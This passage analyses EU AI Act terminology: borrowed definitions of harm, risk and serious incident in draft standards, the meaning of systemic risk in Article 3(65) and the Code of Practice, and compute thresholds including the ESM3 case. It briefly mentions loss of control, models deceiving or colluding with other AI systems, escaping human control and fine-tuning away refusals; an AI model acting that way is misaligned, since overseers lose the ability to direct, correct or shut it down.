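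The same committee made a similar change elsewhere in the quality management draft. The Act defines a "substantial modification" partly by its effect on compliance with Chapter III, Section 2, which contains the main requirements for high-risk systems. The drafters replaced this reference with "applicable regulatory requirements" and explained the replacement in a note. The result may be broader than the Act, but the note lets reviewers see the change and object to it. To notice the change to "serious incident", they would have to look up the original definition.

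The fourth outcome, "serious harm to property or the environment", has a different defect. In prEN 18228, the word "harm" in this phrase carries a cross-reference to the draft's own definition of harm, which covers injury to people's health and interference with their rights. Replacing the word with its definition gives something like "serious injury to the health of a person to property or the environment", which makes no sense.

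The draft avoids this mistake in its definition of "stakeholder". The borrowed definition included people "affected" by a decision, but the draft uses "affected" to mean adversely impacted, so it changes the word to "impacted" and records the change. Writing "serious damage to property or the environment" would fix "serious incident" just as easily, as would removing the cross-reference so that "harm" has its everyday meaning.

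### Rebuilding "harm"

The AI Act defines risk in terms of harm but does not define harm. JTC 21 started from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to including safety in product standards, which defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In prEN 18228, the committee added interference with fundamental rights to this definition and removed damage to property or the environment.

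Without that addition, a standard based on Guide 51 would miss much of what the Act is for. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants doesn't injure anyone or damage property. By adding rights, the drafters can address discrimination through the same process as electric shock, by identifying hazards, estimating risks and taking measures to reduce them.

The definition of interference is very broad: "impairment of the protection provided". According to a note, interference requires no detriment. If someone looks at another person's private data without consent, that counts as harm even if nothing else happens and the person never finds out. This is a large change for an engineer used to counting injuries, since harm can now occur without visible damage.

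The definition also seems to cover interference that the law permits. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. An identity check that meets those conditions still interferes with privacy, so it is "harm" in the draft's sense. The provider must address the justification later, when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This order is reasonable, but a journalist or judge who read a provider's risk file could easily misread "harm" as meaning "wrong".

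The drafters removed property and the environment from the definition of "harm" late in the process. The quality management draft of October 2025 quotes the definition from an earlier version of prEN 18228, which still counted damage to property or the environment as harm. The phrase "serious harm to property or the environment" made sense under that definition. The drafters apparently then narrowed "harm" without adjusting "serious incident" to match.

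Under the May 2026 draft, damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure is harm only when it can lead to injury or to interference with rights. For example, if an AI system in a chemical plant releases waste into a river that supplies a town's drinking water, the pollution is a harm because it can make people ill. Pollution that only kills fish in a remote river may not be a harm, even though the Act treats serious harm to the environment as a serious incident.

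Property is less clear, because the right to property is a fundamental right under the EU Charter. Someone whose warehouse burns down because of a faulty AI system could claim an interference with that right. The provider might answer that the right protects people mainly against the state. The draft recognises that some rights bind private companies while others bind only states, but it leaves the courts to decide which.

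The narrower definition has a good legal basis. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not mention property or the environment separately. A standard written to support Article 9 can follow that list. But the Act uses "harm" more broadly when it defines serious incidents, so no single definition fits both uses. The drafters needed either two terms or one definition with an explicit exception.

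A company that follows both standards could have two meanings of harm, one for managing risks and one for managing quality, unless the final texts match. The quality management draft also refers readers to Annex F of prEN 18228 for information on fundamental rights, but the May 2026 version has no Annex F and covers fundamental rights in Annex C.

### Two meanings of risk

"Risk" has two established meanings in international standards. ISO/IEC Guide 51 and prEN 18228 share the AI Act's definition, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives".

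Under ISO 31000, the objectives are those of the organisation, and the effect can be good or bad. The chance that a product will sell better than expected is therefore a risk. Under Guide 51, risk concerns only harm, whether or not that harm costs the company anything.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice. A recruitment tool screens 10,000 qualified applicants and wrongly rejects 50 of them because of their age. The company expects two of them to complain, at a cost of €5,000 each, while fixing the fault would cost €40,000. If the company's only objective is profit, the risk is €10,000 and the fix is not worthwhile. Under the Act's definition, the risk is that 50 people lose a fair chance at a job, regardless of how many complain.

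A company could also reach the second result under ISO 31000 by making fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives. But ISO 31000 lets the company choose its objectives, while the Act specifies whose interests count. JTC 21 included an annex on ISO 31000 in its draft, presumably because many companies already use that standard and may confuse the two.

This difference is a large part of why the European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. Like every ISO management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001 follows the common structure in an annex from ISO (2021), which sets out identical clause titles and text, common terms and core definitions. One of these definitions shortens the ISO 31000 definition of risk to "effect of uncertainty". The committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 therefore had little freedom to adopt the product-safety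 meaning.

A management system built to ISO/IEC 42001 would help an organisation set and work towards objectives for AI, which might well include safety. Article 17 instead concerns whether each high-risk system that the provider puts on the market complies with the Act, and certification of the organisation does not show this.

The European drafters redefined several basic terms to fit this purpose. ISO 9000, the vocabulary for quality management, defines quality as the degree to which an object's characteristics fulfil requirements, so one product can have more quality than another. The quality management draft defines it as the "set of characteristics of an object" that fulfils regulatory requirements. A note in CEN's sample explains that the drafters removed the idea of degree and left out customers' expectations. Under this definition, a chatbot that breaks the law lacks quality even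 if customers like it.

The draft changes "requirement" in a similar way. ISO's common text defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", while the draft has "stated and obligatory". The draft's source line records the removal of "generally implied" but not the bigger change, from "or" to "and". A promise in a sales brochure is a requirement under ISO's wording because the company stated it, but under the draft it must also be obligatory.

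Mixing two vocabularies in one document causes problems. The quality management draft defines "performance" twice, once as a "measurable result", from ISO 9000, and once as an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, from the AI Act. Readers are supposed to tell the two apart by entry number, but the definition of "continual improvement" lists performance as 3.1.26, which is the entry for "systematic".

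The draft includes an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse procedures such as those for staff training and document control. It still has to check any procedure that depends on the meaning of "risk", because the same form may now have to be filled in differently.

### Reviewing a borrowed definition

prEN 18228 is still a draft, so its wording may change. The latest stage in iTeh's catalogue entry, as of June 2026, was the enquiry, which began on 7 May 2026, about 15 months after the date originally planned. The entry gives 30 March 2027 as the expected publication date. That is a month after the Commission's standardisation request expires, so the Commission may have to extend the request.

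The Act has changed since the draft as well. Legislators adopted the Omnibus two months after the enquiry began, so the drafters need to compare their definitions with the amended law. EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces Article 3 as it stood on 27 July 2026.

A reviewer can check a borrowed definition in this order:

1. **Find the current versions.** Look for a later draft of the standard and the latest consolidated text of the law. If the definition comes from another draft, check that one too.
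2. **Compare every word.** Include the term itself, the notes and small words such as "all", "or" and "and". Do not rely on the source line.
3. **Check the record.** Each difference should appear in the source line. For the AI Act, differences in meaning should also appear in the foreword and Annex Z. The foreword of the May 2026 draft lists none.
4. **Follow the cross-references.** In prEN 18228, the definition of "intended purpose" refers to "AI system" by the number that belongs to "testing".
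5. **Substitute the definition.** Put it into a few sentences that use the term, then do the same with the defined terms inside it.
6. **Look for hidden duties.** Move any requirement from a definition or note into a numbered clause.
7. **Test the edges.** Try to think of a case that the original covers and the copy does not, and then the reverse. If either exists, the drafters should restore the original wording or explain why they changed it.

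## Defining systemic risk

JTC 21 took many of its definitions from the AI Act. The Act's legislators in turn took the term "systemic risk" from financial law, where its scope is fairly clear. They redefined it for AI models, and lawyers still interpret the new definition in several ways.

### From banks to online platforms

Since 2010, EU financial law has defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. If a large bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money and may fail too, and eventually sound businesses in other industries may be unable to borrow. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the concept to research on such chain reactions, including the bank runs of the 1930s. Financial regulators know which system they are protecting, and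 they can identify many of the links through which a failure would spread by looking at what banks owe each other.

The Digital Services Act uses the same phrase without defining it. Instead, it lists four categories of risk that very large platforms and search engines must assess:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
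- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing

The list is open, so other risks can count. None of the four listed categories requires one harm to cause others. For example, a platform whose design harms a million teenagers independently of one another seems to fall within the last category.

Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, points out that a risk could be "systemic" because it comes from a large technical system or because it threatens a system that society depends on, such as public debate. Palumbo thinks EU law covers both meanings, since a risk's origin alone would hardly justify a new legal category. But researchers have no general theory of how a social system breaks down, so companies have no accepted way to measure how close public debate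 is to failing.

### Article 3(65), element by element

In the AI Act, legislators did write a definition. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic if it meets four conditions:

1. It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market.
3. That impact is due to "their reach", or to harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
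4. It can spread at scale across the value chain (the companies that build products on a model, and their customers).

Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a 2025 paper by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds that this wording allows two interpretations, leaving it unclear where the risk has to come from and how far it has to affect the EU's internal market. This is partly because "impact" describes a model's abilities in "high-impact capabilities" but an effect on the market in "significant impact". Hacker and colleagues examine both questions in more detail.

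The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This threshold rises whenever the best models improve, so an unchanged model's capabilities can stop counting as high-impact. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk, with a statement by the independent experts who chaired its drafting. In July 2025, these experts named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Newer models have since overtaken all three, but the three can still help someone do the same dangerous things as in 2025.

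"Specific to" is ambiguous as well. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings:

1. Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk.
2. Other models pose it too, but the risk is significantly higher with the most advanced ones.
3. The risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, such as writing text, even if other models have it too.

The first reading would exclude nearly everything, because older models can also give some help with cyber-attacks, disinformation or biological weapons. Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition, but conclude that the second reading fits the law best. A recital describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also assumes in its guidelines that ordinary text or image generation is not a high-impact capability.

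An example with invented numbers illustrates the second reading. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people, or 10 expected deaths a year. An older model raises the chance to 1.1 in 10,000, which adds 1 expected death, and a new model raises it to 5 in 10,000, which adds 40. The risk is therefore specific to the new model's capabilities. Now suppose that employers use both models to screen job applications, and each model wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants from a minority group. If the new model screens 10 million such applicants, it harms 300,000 people. This risk is not specific to the new model, because the older one would have harmed just as many.

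The second condition is vague because it sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" impact. It is also ambiguous, because "Union market" could mean only trade and commerce, or the market as EU law shapes it, including the rights that companies must respect. Hacker and colleagues prefer the wider meaning because protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's aims. They admit that the wording still seems to require a separate effect on the market, and want legislators to delete the condition.

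Palumbo thinks the AI Act's market test makes little practical difference. Legislators based both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, so in Palumbo's view courts should read both with that purpose in mind. Hacker and colleagues instead conclude that the AI Act did not need a market test, because the Digital Services Act relies on the same power without one.

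In the third condition, "their reach" probably refers to the models' reach, though grammatically it could refer to the reach of their capabilities. Palumbo considers the list of protected interests open in practice because "society as a whole" is so broad. The phrase could even cover unemployment and inequality caused by automation.

The fourth condition does not make clear whether the risk, its impact or its negative effects must be able to spread. The Code applies the condition to the impact. This reading fits a biased model, because its errors appear in every hiring tool built on it. It fits less well when a model helps someone build a biological weapon, because the impact of one attack does not pass from company to company, even if every product built on the model could help the next attacker.

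### Three cases

The table applies these readings to discrimination at scale, help with building a biological weapon, and a faulty update that breaks thousands of services built on the same model. Hacker and colleagues think the law supports the narrow reading of "specific".

| Element and reading | Discrimination | Biological weapon | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, narrow: the risk is much higher with the most advanced models | Unclear | Yes, if they help attackers much more | No |
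| Specific, broad: the most advanced models have the capability involved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market impact, narrow: economic damage | Yes, if bias distorts enough hiring or lending | Yes for a mass attack, doubtful for a small one | Yes |
| Market impact, broad: includes harm to rights and society | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spread, narrow: the harm passes through products built on the model | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
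| Spread, broad: those products make the same harm possible elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It is unclear whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk on the narrow reading, because the research is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite studies in which further training reduced some explicit biases in larger models, and others in which implicit bias grew with size in two model families. They conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because companies use the most advanced models for more purposes and people trust them more. This reasoning is not entirely convincing, since wide use is not a capability, and a cheaper, weaker model might be used even more widely. Their argument about the market is stronger. Discrimination can also do economic damage, because biased hiring tools keep people out of jobs they would do well and biased credit scoring keeps capital from people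 who could use it.

Help with a biological weapon fits two of the conditions poorly, though few people would deny that it is a systemic risk. An attack that killed a dozen people might have no significant effect on the Union market. People who call this risk systemic are probably thinking of how severe it could be, which the definition covers only indirectly.

Of the three, the shared failure is the most like a banking crisis. The narrow reading clearly excludes it, because a mediocre model would cause the same disruption if enough companies relied on it. Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act focuses on the properties of a single component, while research on financial crises focuses on how components interact. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, uses the term in a sense closer to the financial one.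 It counts dependence on a few model providers as a systemic risk if, among other things, the dependence could impair all or part of a sector and the risk comes from the AI models themselves.

The broad readings have the opposite weakness of excluding too little. All three cases pass every test, so these readings hardly help a company decide what to assess first.

### How the Code turned the concept into a list

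A provider cannot test a model for harm to "society as a whole", so the Code's drafters needed something more concrete. Their choices matter because the Code, though formally voluntary, is almost binding in practice, according to Torraco's *Taming systemic risk*.

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists the six types of systemic risk in the first draft, from late 2024. The table compares them with the final text.

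| Type in the first draft | Treatment in the final Code |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Every provider must assess it |
| Offensive cybersecurity risks | Every provider must assess it |
| Loss of control | Every provider must assess it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Every provider must assess it, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research and development | A source of risk, and partly covered by loss of control |
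| Large-scale discrimination | An example that providers must consider when they look for further risks |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) assumes that only a few companies will have models with systemic risk, and warns that later versions might have to change considerably if that number grows. It also asks providers to consider sources of risk, including a model's tendency to deceive and its discriminatory bias. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticises the section on systemic risk as ambiguous because it leaves a lot to each provider's subjective assessment.

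The biggest change came in the third draft, which the chairs presented on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The draft separated "selected" systemic risks, which providers had to assess, from other types "for potential consideration". It put risks to fundamental rights in the second group, which made assessing them optional.

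In the final text of July 2025, the drafters named four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** making attacks or accidents with such materials much easier to cause, or much more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
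- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

A provider must treat all four as systemic risks of its model. It must also look for others, in three steps:

1. **Compile a list.** The provider starts from five types of risk, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples that it must draw on, such as risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. It must also take account of serious incidents and of relevant information from the AI Office.
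2. **Analyse each risk.** The provider considers the risk's sources and whether it has three "essential characteristics". Six "contributing" characteristics also matter, including whether the harm would happen quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse.
3. **Decide which risks are systemic.**

The final text is stricter on fundamental rights than the third draft because providers must now consider risks to those rights, although they can still conclude that none of these risks is systemic.

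That conclusion may be easy to reach, because the three essential characteristics repeat the Act's definition almost word for word. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and have an impact that can spread at scale. A provider that puts discrimination on its list must then decide whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, which the research has not settled. If the provider decides that it isn't, it can drop the risk. The Code's glossary defines eight terms that begin with "systemic risk", from "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to "systemic risk tiers", but not "systemic risk" itself.

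Because four risks are specified as systemic, no one has to argue about whether they qualify. For each of these, the provider must also define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Those who wanted the list to centre on severe safety risks could start with the wording of the Act. According to the chairs, the legal definition mainly requires that a risk be specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. They drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and asked the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to such risks. The risk that a model helps someone design a pathogen fits this definition better than bias does, because that ability grows with the model's general ability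 in biology.

Another argument is that different parties are best placed to prevent different harms. The company that trained a model is best placed to find out whether it can help someone build a weapon, and a bank or employer that uses the model would not check. Whether a model discriminates in hiring depends partly on how an employer uses it, and the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use with its own duties. The drafters relied on this division of labour in the third draft, writing that the optional risks were "better addressed" through the rules on AI systems and other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act. Hacker and colleagues add that providers would have found the costs of covering fundamental rights harder to predict.

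The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, had objected to the list since the first draft. CDT (2024) argued that it favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over risks to fundamental rights for which there was already evidence. That judgement was about the models of 2024, and at least cyber-attacks are no longer theoretical. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, similarly warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the same draft, that providers would spend so much effort on the listed categories that risks with better evidence would get too little. It was still unhappy with the selection in the third draft, but welcomed the plan to update the Code regularly.

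Making these risks optional would also have affected other parts of the Code. In a joint letter with other civil society groups, CDT (2025) pointed out that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had identified. Providers could also withhold information about risks they had not selected from companies that build on their models. A start-up making a hiring tool might then never learn that the underlying model was biased.

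CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes the claim that other laws would cover these risks, arguing that existing digital rules do not deal with risks that emerge from the models themselves. The General Data Protection Regulation concerns personal data, and the risk duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. The Omnibus has strengthened CDT's argument by delaying the high-risk rules on recruitment and credit assessment until December 2027. Hacker and colleagues note that many ordinary uses of chatbots are not on the Act's high-risk list, so even the delayed rules would not cover them.

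The Act's wording gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights alongside safety and public security, which supports CDT, but it also requires every systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which supports the chairs. As a compromise, the drafters required providers to consider both kinds of risk but classified only the four named risks as systemic in advance. Harmful manipulation, one of the four, is a partial exception to this split because the Code's description of it mentions damage to fundamental rights and democratic processes. Its inclusion suggests that a risk to rights could be added to the main list if it clearly grew with a model's capabilities.

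### Carey's objection to the concept

Carey attributes the treatment of fundamental rights to a deeper problem, the lack of knowledge about the risks of AI models. In finance, systemic risk arises mostly inside a system that economists have studied for decades, whereas much of the risk from AI models arises from how they interact with the rest of society, and nobody has seen most of the harms yet. In Carey's view, legislators used "systemic risk" to stand for this lack of knowledge, and so made uncertainty a legal category.

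Carey argues that a law about risk depends on experts to identify the danger, but the science on advanced AI is not settled. Authorities and courts therefore have to choose which experts to believe, and a view that scientists later abandon may remain in the law. Carey's example is the EU fishing rules on net mesh, which were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later began to suspect that catching only the big fish left a poorer breeding stock.

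Second, the Act's tests compare a new model with the capabilities of earlier ones, or with the computing power that earlier ones needed, and neither comparison shows what harm the law is meant to prevent. Third, Carey expects that companies left to interpret the term will concentrate on risks they can measure, and cites the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights as an example.

The third step needs some qualification because Carey's article, though published in August 2025, discusses the third draft of the Code. The final version brought fundamental rights back into the compulsory process. The prediction may still prove right, because each company decides for itself whether a hard-to-measure risk is "specific" and "significant".

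Carey also describes a regulatory gap between models and the products built on them. Few duties may apply to a chatbot itself because it has no high-risk use, even though the public uses the chatbot rather than the bare model. The Code addresses part of this problem, as its signatories recognise that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software into which others may integrate their model. But the duty stays with the model's provider, who may know little about the finished product.

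Even so, an open definition with a list that experts can revise may be the most reasonable response to uncertainty. Carey does not argue against regulating these models, and recognises that detailed rules would work badly in an unpredictable future. A closed definition would have required legislators to guess which few risks would matter in five years. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) found 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it in the academic literature, and legislators had no agreed way to choose among them.

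The Code can also adapt to some extent without being reworded. Its list of risk sources is open-ended, and a provider must consider information from the AI Office about new risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the listed sources already cover many of the concerns about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These sources include a model's ability to learn new tasks and its tendency to collude with other AI systems.

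*A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) argues that the Act wrongly treats systemic risk as a settled idea, when researchers and regulators still disagree about it, and as a property of models, when much depends on how people use them. Khutsishvili proposes treating such categories as provisional and revising them as knowledge improves.

This defence works only if someone revises the list. The chairs asked the Commission to announce an updating procedure alongside the Code, including regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in exceptional cases. A two-year cycle would put the first review in July 2027, so until then a lot depends on how the AI Office interprets the definition.

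### Interpretation in 2026

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025) argues that ambiguities in the legal text give the AI Office substantial discretion over enforcement priorities and what compliance requires. In April 2026, researchers launched the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, the first scholarly commentary devoted to this part of the Act. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). The contributors therefore set out the best arguments for each reading and do not always choose one. This should help a company's lawyers see where they are exposed, but they cannot learn from it what the AI Office will decide.

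The Omnibus brought the EU's two meanings of systemic risk closer together in practice. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Omnibus clarified that the AI Office can enforce the AI Act against AI systems embedded in very large platforms and search engines. ChatGPT became one of these services in August 2026, so OpenAI now has to assess systemic risks under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

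A recital in the AI Act is meant to prevent duplication. If a very large platform or search engine contains an AI model and meets its risk duties under the Digital Services Act, authorities should presume that it has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, except for significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. An assessment of ChatGPT's effects on elections might therefore count under both laws, but OpenAI would probably still need to assess separately whether its models could escape human control.

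The overlap between the Digital Services Act and the AI Act protects some people from discrimination more than others. The Digital Services Act expressly covers non-discrimination, so OpenAI must assess that risk in ChatGPT's search function even if it decides that the risk is not "specific" enough for the AI Act. The Digital Services Act does not apply if a bank uses the same model to assess loan applications. Until the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply, the applicants' protection under that Act depends largely on whether OpenAI considers discrimination a systemic risk of its model.

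## Setting scope by numbers

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Its provider then has the duties that go with systemic risk, unless it can show that the model is an exception. Legislators used the number of operations as a shortcut, since a provider can count them but cannot measure whether its model's impact on the Union market would be "significant".

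The count, known as training compute, is a proxy threshold, meaning a measurable number used in place of the property the rule is about. Legislators care about what a model can do, and for years the models that took the most compute to train were usually the most capable. Compute is also more practical to use than capability tests, because a developer has to reserve chips in advance and so knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts. The developer can test the model's capabilities only after training, and experts may disagree about which tests matter.

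### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, a company whose expensive training run went badly could submit test results showing that its model is far behind the leading ones. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the duties still apply.

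The number therefore decides who has to make the case. Above 10^25 operations the provider has to persuade the Commission, and below it the Commission has to justify bringing the model into scope. The Commission can do this by designating the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

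- the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations
- the model's reach in the internal market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
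- the number of registered end users

Several of these criteria are also proxies, but the Commission can weigh them together, so a model that is unusual in one respect can still be in scope. This also means that a company below the threshold cannot be sure in advance that it is out of scope.

The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. As the best models improve, a model trained with 10^25 operations falls further behind them, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Whether to raise or lower it depends on whether the rule is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day or any model with dangerous capabilities.

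### Working out the compute

Most language models learn from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, engineers usually estimate training compute like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from two steps. Making a prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

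A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just below the EU threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the estimate rises to 1.02 × 10^25, just above it. The two models would probably be hard to tell apart in use, but only the provider of the one trained on more tokens would have to notify the Commission.

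According to a recital in the AI Act, the count includes both the first training run and later work meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and generating synthetic training data. If the developer of the 15-trillion-token model uses another 1.2 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, the total also reaches 1.02 × 10^25.

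For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. Training a trillion-parameter model that activates 50 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 4.5 × 10^24 operations. That is half the compute of the dense model, which has a tenth as many parameters.

### The Commission's guidelines

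The Act sets no compute threshold for counting as a general-purpose model, but the Commission added one in its July 2025 guidelines on the scope of these duties. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or produce images or video from text. Both criteria are only indicative, so a model that meets them can still be out of scope if it does only a narrow set of tasks, such as generating song lyrics.

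These figures were still in use in May 2026, when *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) applied them to a biological model. It notes that the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

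A third of the original compute is far more than most companies use for fine-tuning, so the rule exempts nearly all of them. But the amount of compute used for a modification is a poor measure of its effect. A company could use a tiny fraction of the original compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which may matter more for safety than months of extra training on Portuguese text.

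The company also has to know whether it has changed the model or only the product around it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, find that existing laws and standards draw this boundary poorly. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, such as an interface. Under these definitions, a company that gives a chatbot new instructions or connects it to a database has not modified the model, even if the chatbot behaves very differently.

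The guidelines also accept an estimate of compute if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%. The invented model with an estimated 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 leaves room for a true figure over the threshold. A margin of this size is reasonable because developers cannot count every operation exactly, but a provider near the threshold has an incentive to choose the method that gives the lower number. An authority checking the estimate should ask for the assumptions as well as the total.

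The table lists the compute thresholds in the AI Act and the guidelines, with the one that American states use.

| Training compute | Where it comes from | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23, plus language or text-to-image or text-to-video output | Commission guidelines | The model is probably general-purpose |
| More than a third of the original model's compute | Commission guidelines | A company that modifies a model becomes a provider |
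| More than 10^25 | AI Act, Article 51 | The law presumes high-impact capabilities |
| More than 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois statutes | The model is a "frontier model" |

These thresholds are easy to mix up. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, gives 10^25 operations as the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, but that figure is the threshold for systemic risk. A reader of the note could wrongly conclude that a model trained with 10^24 operations has no duties in the EU.

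### ESM3: a possible danger with little compute

A proxy can fail by leaving out something dangerous. Qureshi and colleagues argue that this has happened with ESM3, a family of protein-design models. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for developing medicines and vaccines, but Qureshi and colleagues worry that it could also help someone make a biological weapon. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier.

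They describe these judgements as subjective and did not test them in experiments. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk, since an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and skill. The argument for regulating ESM3 is therefore that somebody should have to assess the danger, as the duties on systemic risk would require.

ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the developer offers the other two only through an online service. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest because it is the easiest for an attacker to copy. They state that its training took 1.07 × 10^24 operations on 771 billion tokens. That would put it well above the 10^23 indicator, so only its lack of human language would keep it out of scope.

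That figure looks wrong. For 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a tenth of the indicator. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which would reach it if trained on the same data a little more than twice.

The correction widens the gap in the rules. Qureshi and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that the Commission drop the language requirement from its guidelines. If it did so and kept the 10^23 indicator, the largest ESM3 would meet the indicator, but the small version that anyone can download would not. Lowering the indicator enough to include it would also bring in many harmless models. For example, a language model with 1 billion parameters needs only 6 × 10^21 operations to train on a trillion tokens.

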